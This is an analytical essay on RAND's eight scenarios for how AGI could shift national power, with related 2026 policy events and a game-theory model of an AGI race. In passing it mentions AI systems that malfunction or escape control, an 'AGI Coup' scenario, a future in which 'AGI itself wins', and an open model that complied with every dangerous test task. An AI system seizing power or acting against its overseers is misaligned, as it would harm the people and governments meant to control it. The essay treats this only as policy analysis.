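# RAND's Eight Scenarios for AGI and the Rise and Fall of Nations

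## What is the RAND report, and how were its eight scenarios made?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do any intellectual work a person can do. No one has settled how it would affect the balance of power between countries, and there is little scholarly literature on the question. In July 2025 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which explores the question through eight imagined futures. Each scenario opens with a vignette, a short piece of fiction about how the world turned out, and then discusses the assumptions that would have to hold for that world to come about.

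The lead author, Barry Pavel, directs RAND's National Security Research Division and has worked in the field for more than three decades. The six co-authors include specialists in China, export controls and risk assessment for AI systems. RAND funded the report with operating income and gifts from its supporters, and Pavel and his colleagues name no client. They write mainly for American policymakers, who might use the scenarios to prepare the United States and its allies.

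The report defines AGI as AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform", and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as machines that far outperform humans in every field. A footnote explains that the report asks what very capable AI would do to geopolitics and doesn't try to settle what AGI is. That is fair, but it causes trouble with dates. The report cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. A later RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates two questions in the same survey. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires people to put the machines to use. National power surely depends on use as much as on capability, so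 the 69-year gap matters a good deal to anyone planning around the scenarios.

### The 2023 paper

Four of the seven authors had covered some of this subject before. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described four scenarios that differ in who controls the development of AI. In the first, American companies lead with little government regulation. In the second, the US government takes over and nationalizes computing resources, in an effort like the Manhattan Project. In the third, three Chinese organizations announce a breakthrough that surprises the West. In the fourth, a worldwide consortium of governments, companies and universities controls development.

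The experts RAND consulted for that paper agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI, because the United States was better at letting private firms innovate. China might still do better at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons. The paper also argued that nuclear nonproliferation relies on scarce inputs that governments can withhold, whereas the data and computing power needed for AI were widely available to companies large and small. It concluded that denying access would not be enough and that governments should concentrate on resilience.

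By 2025 both judgments had shifted. Virtually all the experts interviewed for the new report put China second only to the United States, and Pavel and colleagues call it the "current pacing threat". They also treat advanced chips as an input that governments can control, and suggest that export controls could confine AGI development to a few actors. This second change is important because the later report's main variable is how concentrated AGI development becomes, and governments would have little say in that if the 2023 view of chokepoints were right. Pavel and colleagues neither cite the earlier paper nor explain what changed their minds.

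### From draft scenarios to the final eight

The researchers began with a literature review, searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They found the subject "highly undertheorized", and then collected statements from industry, technologists and independent journalists. Next, they drafted a first set of scenarios and tested them in 26 semistructured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but lets the conversation go beyond it. The interviewees were AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, whom the team chose as prominent commentators. After the interviews and some further reading, the team revised the drafts into the eight published scenarios.

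The interviewees never saw those eight. The interview protocol promises them "four potential outcomes" for the governance of AGI and then lists five:

- a "New Renaissance", in which humans keep AGI in check and science flourishes;
- a "Corked Bottle", in which they judge the risks too great and halt development;
- a world in which AGI itself wins and the role of humans is uncertain;
- a world in which one country or alliance harnesses AGI and leaves the others out;
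- anarchy, in which nonstate actors harness it and states weaken.

The first two count as successes for governance and the other three as failures. Most of these ideas reappear in recognizable form in the final set, and the Corked Bottle kept its name. But the interviewees heard about futures in which governance succeeds or fails, while the published scenarios are sorted by which states gain power. The final eight therefore shouldn't be read as futures that 26 experts examined and found plausible.

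The interviews could have supplied another kind of evidence, since the protocol included questions for each expert about which outcome is most likely, which is preferable, and what would follow if private companies led development or if the US government took it over. Pavel and colleagues summarize the answers by theme, with phrases such as "many experts" and "virtually all interviewees", but don't say how many experts thought each outcome most likely.

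The RAND researchers chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They included tail risks (events of low probability and extreme consequence) because even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a government response. The exercise assumes that AGI is possible and that it will be transformative. Sarma and colleagues defend a similar approach, pointing out that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its odds. This is a good argument for having contingency plans, but it doesn't help governments divide a limited budget among eight contingencies. That seems to require some view of their relative likelihood.

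### Two axes

The final scenarios fill a grid, with one axis for how centralized AGI development is. Development is centralized when one actor or a small coalition leads it, and decentralized when several or many actors can build AGI and are in a close race. According to Pavel and colleagues, high costs, especially for compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models), and strict export controls favor centralization. A technical breakthrough that made training cheap would favor decentralization. So would the release or theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), since these are files that anyone can copy.

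The second axis is the geopolitical outcome. Interviewees disliked the idea that the United States would simply "win" or "lose", and the authors chose four end states: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because development halts. Combining the two axes gives the eight scenarios, in which PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | Development is halted |
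|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralized: multiple actors race closely** | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 2. Cold War 2 | 3. The Wild Frontier | 4. The Corked Bottle |
| **Centralized: one actor leads** | 5. The New '90s (US leadership) | 6. Authoritarian Advantage (PRC dominance) | 7. The AGI Coup | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

Competition between the United States and China appears in many of the scenarios. It is one of six recurring factors that the authors identify in their conclusion, not one of the axes. The other five are centralization itself, relations between government and industry, the capacity for international governance, the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) and economic disruption.

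The first axis of the grid is a cause and the second is a result. The authors picked the results in advance and then asked what else would have to be true for each to follow. In the usual two-by-two grid of scenario planning, both axes are uncertain causes, and the planner works out what each combination would lead to. The authors concede that their axes are not fully independent, because geopolitical decisions, such as a ban on chip exports, can determine how centralized development is.

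### Assumptions without signposts

Pavel and colleagues say that they drew inspiration from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends had stopped being a safe way to plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set it out in five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions behind an existing plan, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to it.
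2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Define signposts, which are observable events, or levels crossed, that plainly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if its failure would be welcome.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case an assumption fails anyway.

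One of their examples is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices could fall if European countries dropped an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35 percent of their market, which a political thaw could lead them to do. Shell's planners therefore imagined a reforming Soviet Union, listed people who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for them to rise. As a hedge, Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost.

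The AGI report carries out only part of this method. Dewar and colleagues start with an organization's existing plan and imagine worlds in which one of its assumptions has failed. Pavel and colleagues have no existing plan to test, and instead reason back from imagined worlds to the assumptions. They state these assumptions clearly and often note what would follow if they proved false. They say that they used the method to "tease out important signposts", but they list none that an official could monitor. For instance, the New '90s vignette puts foreign developers more than a year behind the United States. That gap could easily serve as a signpost if the report named a way to measure it and someone to track it, but the report names neither.

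Some of this is excusable. Dewar and colleagues allow planners to stop partway, and found that even a partial exercise can change how people think about the future. They also acknowledge that political signposts are hard to write. Participants at an Army workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but despite a concerted effort they could not name a single incident that would clearly signal its arrival. Signposts for technological change were much easier to write because weapons tests and deployments are visible. By that reasoning, it should have been possible to write signposts for at least the centralization axis. Candidates include the cost of training a leading model and the number of developers close behind the leader.

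In a later RAND report, which language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues go further and call for explicit triggers tied to observable indicators. Their two examples are AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. If either appears, they argue, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off. They also caution against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. The two positions are compatible if a trigger requires officials to reconsider their assumptions but doesn't dictate what they do next.

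These triggers would not complete the 2025 report, however. They track how far AI has come, and Sarma and colleagues expressly leave aside countries' relative capabilities, which the outcome axis covers. A separate RAND project comes closer to the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor through an AI crisis. Each crisis is also meant as a signpost on the way to a transformed world. Gregory Smith worked on both projects. Still, rehearsing a crisis does not replace having a list of things to watch.

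### Limits, and the view from elsewhere

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the eight scenarios are not exhaustive and that their assumptions may turn out to be false. They also acknowledge that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so technical matters may have crowded out others, and any blind spot the experts shared may have passed into the scenarios. A further limit is that the opening assumptions exclude a future in which AI stops improving on its own. In both "halted" scenarios, people stop AGI, out of fear or through conflict. Sarma and colleagues, however, consider a long stagnation plausible and name a technical plateau, a shortage of compute and tighter credit among the possible causes.

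A more basic objection is that the outcome axis classifies every future by its effect on American power. Even a halt in AGI development is treated as the case in which AGI doesn't change that power. This focus makes sense in advice to Washington, but it obscures the effects on other countries. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible end state, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of the rest of the world. They include it in the first two columns because, they say, such gains tend to favor one side or the other. A government in Brasília or New Delhi may care less about which side comes out ahead than about both increasing their lead over its own country.

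Scenarios written for such governments look quite different. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses two causes as axes: the speed of progress in the most advanced AI, and the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of cheaper ones, including open-source ones. In "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the means and the motive to keep its best models to itself. RAND puts a commanding American lead in the first column of its grid, as a success, but it is among the most dangerous outcomes for countries without access to those models.

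Winter-Levy and co-authors recount that in 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, though it later lifted the order. The most general advice Winter-Levy and co-authors give middle powers is to find a position in the AI supply chain that the United States cannot do without, because such leverage helps in almost every future they consider. Pavel and colleagues also observe that Washington needs its allies' help to deny chips to its adversaries. They treat that help as a condition of American success and say little about what the allies could ask for in return.

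## What happens if several actors develop AGI?

### Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads

The United States needs its allies most in the first scenario. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The military balance holds because defensive uses of the technology keep pace with offensive ones. American and European regulators agree on common rules that allow rapid deployment of AGI on both sides of the Atlantic and keep chips and other inputs away from adversaries. China and Russia also make breakthroughs but can't fully exploit them. American firms, universities and agencies put AGI to work faster, and the US technological lead grows.

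Pavel and colleagues say that many policymakers and technologists hope for a scenario like this. They compare it to the internet, which the United States developed, shared first with its allies, and then took a leading role in governing. The comparison is only partly apt, since the United States benefited from the internet as it spread around the world, but in this scenario it benefits by keeping AGI from its rivals.

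Several conditions must hold at once. The United States must keep its lead in research and talent. AGI must earn money, because private firms pay for most of the work and would otherwise stop investing. Allies must keep cooperating on chips, and developers must solve alignment well enough for people to rely on the systems.

Defense must also keep pace with offense, and recent evidence is discouraging. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's findings, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks in October 2026. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker could have reached users first. This is one browser, but most software has a similar delay between writing a fix and getting it installed.

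The authors also question the more basic premise that leading is better than following. They write that it is "not entirely clear" whether technical leadership in AI brings geopolitical advantage. A fast follower, which copies each advance soon after it appears, might get most of the benefit, but a follower without enough compute might never catch up.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to think a follower could even overtake the leader. The "pentathlon" is RAND's name for five races among countries: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to gain military power from AI, and to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. Jackson separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it. The winner of the sprint begins to receive a stream of benefits rather than a one-time prize, along with continuing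 harms from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The country that accumulates the most net benefit wins in the long run.

For example, suppose one country gets advanced AI two years early and gains 100 a year from it, but loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The first is 120 ahead when the second starts, but the second gains 20 a year on it and catches up after six years.

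Jackson expects accidents to be common because they are hard to avoid in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and because companies are poorly prepared. In a survey he cites, only one in five firms already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But his scenarios are hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate the costs for any particular country. His argument also depends on the marathon taking place. A follower might never get six years if the leader's AI rapidly improved itself or the leader used it to shut rivals out.

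Still, his account fits RAND's vignette better than the paper's emphasis on technical leadership does. In the vignette, four regions invent AGI, and the United States pulls ahead because it adopts the technology faster and denies its rivals the chips to do the same.

### Cold War 2

If that denial fails, the second scenario may follow, in which the United States and China each try to keep resources from the other but both develop roughly equivalent AGI. They deploy autonomous drones, ships and cyberweapons, compete to lock other countries into their systems, and confront each other over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Neither will slow down, and they have little room to cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the arms race of the first Cold War.

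The scenario assumes that AGI stays about as expensive as advanced AI is today, so only large companies and states can afford it. It also assumes that China can obtain the inputs it needs.

RAND places parity under "empowers US adversaries" because it defines each outcome by comparison with the world before AGI. In this scenario, the United States loses the clear economic and military edge it began with, so China gains relative power without moving ahead. The scenario would stay in that column even if Americans became far richer and safer in absolute terms. The column also contains a world in which China dominates, which a planner would want to prepare for very differently.

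Two Moonshots, one of the RAND crisis exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, put participants in nearly this position. RAND ran it six times. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

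Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and discussed giving those companies access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed over how hard to push against China. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. How much risk participants would accept in a crisis thus depended partly on how much they thought a lead was worth, a question Pavel and colleagues leave open in their first scenario. Six runs of one exercise aren't enough to predict what a real administration would do.

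The two governments have since found more to discuss than the vignette suggests. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, after Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement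 addresses one of the vignette's main dangers, an unintended clash between automated weapons.

These agreements, however, are limited and lack detail. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Washington kept chip export controls out of its proposal. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nothing announced so far limits what either country may build. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 but continued their arms race for another quarter of a century. RAND's paper was probably too pessimistic about the chances of talks, but the rivalry it describes remains.

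### The Wild Frontier

In the third scenario, no government can control who has AGI. Export controls fail, new chipmakers appear, and powerful models spread because developers release them, someone steals them, or AGI proves cheap to build. Companies rush to automate, criminals launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and reckless developers train superintelligent systems that malfunction. States exhaust their resources dealing with all this at once, and the United States and its adversaries both lose power to a wider set of actors.

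Pavel and colleagues compare a world where several actors have AGI to cyber operations today, which many groups can carry out, and to the spread of nuclear weapons that Americans feared in the 1960s after China's first test. Those fears proved exaggerated, since only nine states have nuclear weapons now. But bomb materials are scarce and hard to make, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, so the nuclear precedent is only somewhat reassuring.

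The authors list as a key assumption that AGI is "cheap and easy" to develop. Their vignette doesn't require this, because even a very expensive model could spread through release or theft. The evidence from open-weight models concerns spread through release rather than the cost of development. These models are now close behind the best closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026 on its aggregate measure of capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

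How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. An average of four months may therefore understate the lag.

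Even a very short lag would not show that training is cheap, because the lag measures only the time between two finished models. According to Tunguz (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, and training such a model takes much more hardware than running it. But only the developer has to pay for the training. Everyone who downloads the weights pays only to run the model, so many people can have a capability that only a few organizations can produce.

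This makes the Wild Frontier easier to reach than the "cheap and easy" assumption suggests, and perhaps easier to prevent. If open developers were still a few months behind when someone built AGI, and still released their best work, almost anyone with enough hardware could soon have it. If they stopped releasing, whether for profit or because their governments told them to, the spread would slow sharply. A few companies will make that decision, and many of them are Chinese companies over which Washington has little direct influence.

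A few months' lead gives defenders time to use the strongest models before attackers have anything similar. The British institute warns that this time is shrinking, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open models can also have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

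None of this shows that states would lose power overall. Governments would have AGI too, and the largest would have far more computing power to run it on than any criminal group. Pavel and colleagues argue, plausibly, that many simultaneous threats would use up American resources. The scenario seems weakest in not explaining why AGI wouldn't strengthen the police and the army more than it strengthens those threats.

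### The Corked Bottle

The fourth scenario begins when an AI system malfunctions and causes a disaster, such as damage to critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of their data centers. The United States and China both sign but cheat. Because verification is patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of a violation, such as scientific breakthroughs or a jump in economic growth.

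AGI should never arrive in this column, and so should have no effect on geopolitics. But in the vignette, both governments keep funding AGI at a slower pace, explore its military uses, and consider breaking the treaty openly. This is closer to a slow Cold War 2, and the balance of power could shift a great deal if one side cheated more successfully. Elsewhere the paper describes the column as development that is "halted or significantly delayed", which fits the vignette better but means dropping the claim that nothing changes.

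The paper's historical analogies here are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The 1987 treaty is a surprising model for patchy verification, because it provided for intrusive on-site inspections and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it.

The treaty can work only if the warning comes early and AGI is still so expensive that only a few countries need to comply. Governments must also want limits, and the United States, one of the two whose participation is essential, currently does not. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Changing Trump's position would presumably take a serious accident, as the scenario supposes.

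### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Pavel and colleagues say that the two powers in the Corked Bottle are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Another RAND team, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, built a small mathematical model of the race that can be used to check this (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In the model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which stands for such dangers as misuse, loss of control or war. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x, less than one half, of getting there first. If both choose the same pace, their chances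 are equal.

A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Its own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer the loss c regardless, and accelerating too brings a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). This gain is always positive when the first-mover prize is larger than the follower's, so a country that expects its rival to race will race as well. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also causes the loss c, so a country benefits from accelerating only if the gain is larger than c.

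If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70, compared with 60 if both hold back, so it accelerates. Its rival reasons the same way, and they end up with 50 each. This is a true prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, so neither has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. However, mutual acceleration is also stable, and it leaves each with 30. This is a coordination game, in which the two countries must trust each other enough to reach the better result.

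The value of B depends on the fast-follower question. If following is nearly as good as leading, so that B is 80 rather than 20, the gain from racing falls from 20 to 5, and even the smaller loss of 10 turns the dilemma into a coordination game. A government that exaggerates the value of being first may therefore create a dilemma where none existed.

An accident bad enough to produce a treaty would presumably raise c in the minds of both governments. If c rose enough, the Corked Bottle would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would cheat because it couldn't tell whether the other was cheating, so better inspections could solve much of the problem. If c remained too low, each would want to cheat even after inspectors had shown that the other was complying, and the treaty would need some way to punish violations.

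Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and in the meantime each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. These are C if both stay at baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

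When AGI looks distant, p is close to 1 and the left side is close to zero, so restraint holds as long as careful development is more beneficial in the meantime. The first-mover prize matters more when AGI looks near, and restraint becomes harder to maintain if that prize outweighs the downside. This supports the scenario's assumption that the warning must come early. Countries can also deter cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but only if they can detect the cheating.

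The model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly develop AGI, so it can represent a slowdown but not a halt. It also treats the countries as identical, which leaves out the American lead.

### A slowdown that both sides can check

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, makes a more ambitious proposal, called Plan A, that starts from the verification problem. The group had earlier written a widely read scenario of an AI race. In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The group recommends this plan but doesn't expect it to happen.

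Development continues in secret in the Corked Bottle, but under Plan A it continues in the open, and each country regulates its own companies while other countries check what those companies are doing. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, report the plan's three arguments that this is practical. About 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. In terms of RAND's model, shared research would shrink the gap between A and B, and inspections would give each side reason to trust the other.

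Critics doubt that this is enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make computing visible but gives no procedure for deciding what to do next. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead. China would welcome access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. RAND's model can't capture this objection because its two countries start level.

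Friedman's objection to the terms of the bargain is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to verification itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advised the US government in August 2026 to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Those measures would be useful for a much more modest agreement than Plan A, and negotiators could start on them before either country decides what it is willing to give up.

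## What happens if one actor leads AGI development?

### The New '90s

A government with a commanding lead has less reason to bargain than one in a close race. In the fifth scenario, the United States has such a lead, and American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with the government. The technology favors attackers, partly because it is much better at finding security flaws in software than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and decides not to let AGI spread widely. Foreign developers are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. AGI speeds up American research and benefits the economy and the armed forces, and the United States decides who else gets access.

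Pavel and colleagues assume that the United States relies far less on other countries here than in their first scenario, that it can keep AGI away from hostile actors, and that AGI doesn't undermine the legitimacy of the state. Developers must also have solved alignment. The vignette is a little inconsistent about control, because the government opposes wide diffusion but new data centers let both small and large companies develop AGI. A licensing system could reconcile the two if companies built the models and officials decided which to release.

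RAND's Eight Scenarios for AGI and the Rise and Fall of Nations acknowledges that its historical analogies are weaker for this scenario. It compares the scenario to the American position after the Cold War and to Britain's early lead in the Industrial Revolution. But the United States stood alone in the 1990s mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed, not because it had a monopoly on some technology. Britain did try to keep a technology to itself, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Even so, Samuel Slater sailed to the United States in 1789 having memorized the workings of British spinning machines, and American mills were using such machines within a few years.

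Washington moved toward control of AI in 2026, for roughly the reason the vignette gives. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to draw up a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review before release. The order stated that it did not make licensing mandatory. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

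The department lifted the controls on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, but the conservative American Enterprise Institute also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. The administration has not published its framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

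These events support the assumption that fear of cyberattacks could push even a government that had promised to leave AI companies alone toward controlling them. But deciding who may use a finished model gives a government much less control than directing the development of the next one. The government and Anthropic were not close partners either, as the Defense Department had been fighting the company in court since February over whether to designate it a "supply chain risk". Government control can also weaken the lead it is meant to protect. According to a June analysis on the legal website Lawfare, the ban on foreign access would, in the long term, make it very hard for American AI companies to secure the foreign talent they need.

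There is less evidence of an American lead of more than a year. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind, although China has far less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They based this on Huawei's chip sales and on how much power the site's computers could draw, which they worked out from satellite images of its cooling equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*).

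Two sites can't represent two countries, but estimates of chip production also suggest that the United States is well ahead of China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. A major bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

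But Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely in data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

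So far, a large gap in computing power has produced only a small gap in model capabilities. The gap in computing power may matter more once AGI exists, because every copy needs chips to run on. A country with few chips might build AGI soon after the leader but be unable to use it across its economy. This makes the vignette's long delay in deployment more plausible than its delay in invention.

Its weakest assumption seems to be that the United States is self-reliant. A large share of the world's advanced chips still comes from Taiwan, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Until that changes, American control of AGI will depend on Taiwan, which China claims.

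### Authoritarian Advantage

In the sixth scenario, AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies. China leads in selling the technology and building it into society. It offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The US government is preoccupied with disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It turns to protectionism, which slows growth and strains its alliances.

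In this scenario, China leads in adopting AGI, but the vignette doesn't describe it inventing AGI first or alone. The scenario therefore fits poorly in the row of the grid where one actor leads development. It closely resembles the Multilateral Coalition of Democracies, except that faster adoption there favors the United States. Yet RAND classifies that scenario as decentralized and this one as centralized.

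Pavel and colleagues recall that many Western intellectuals and policymakers feared during the Cold War that Soviet planning would outperform markets. It didn't, but they suggest that AGI could remedy some of the old weaknesses of authoritarian rule. One is the "dictator's dilemma", which they take from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. When rulers punish dissent, people flatter them out of fear, and the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can trust what they say. An AGI adviser, which Pavel and colleagues describe as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", would not have this reason to flatter.

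But training an AGI to be loyal could make it less truthful. Developers often train AI by rewarding the behavior they want, so a ruler who rewards welcome answers may get a machine that flatters. Even an honest AGI would need accurate data. If provincial officials exaggerate their factories' output, an AGI that relies on their reports will start from false figures. Sensors could help, since a government can measure electricity use without asking anyone. Learning whether people are loyal is harder, because people who know they are being watched have good reason to act loyal.

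The scenario also treats the two societies unequally. China replaces low-skilled workers with robots, but only the United States suffers unemployment and unrest. The authors assume that authoritarian governments can handle such disruption better, helped by surveillance that identifies dissidents almost perfectly. Repression might keep displaced workers quiet, but it wouldn't give them an income or make them productive. China's chip shortage is another obstacle, because China has little computing power to share with partners abroad if it can't meet its own demand.

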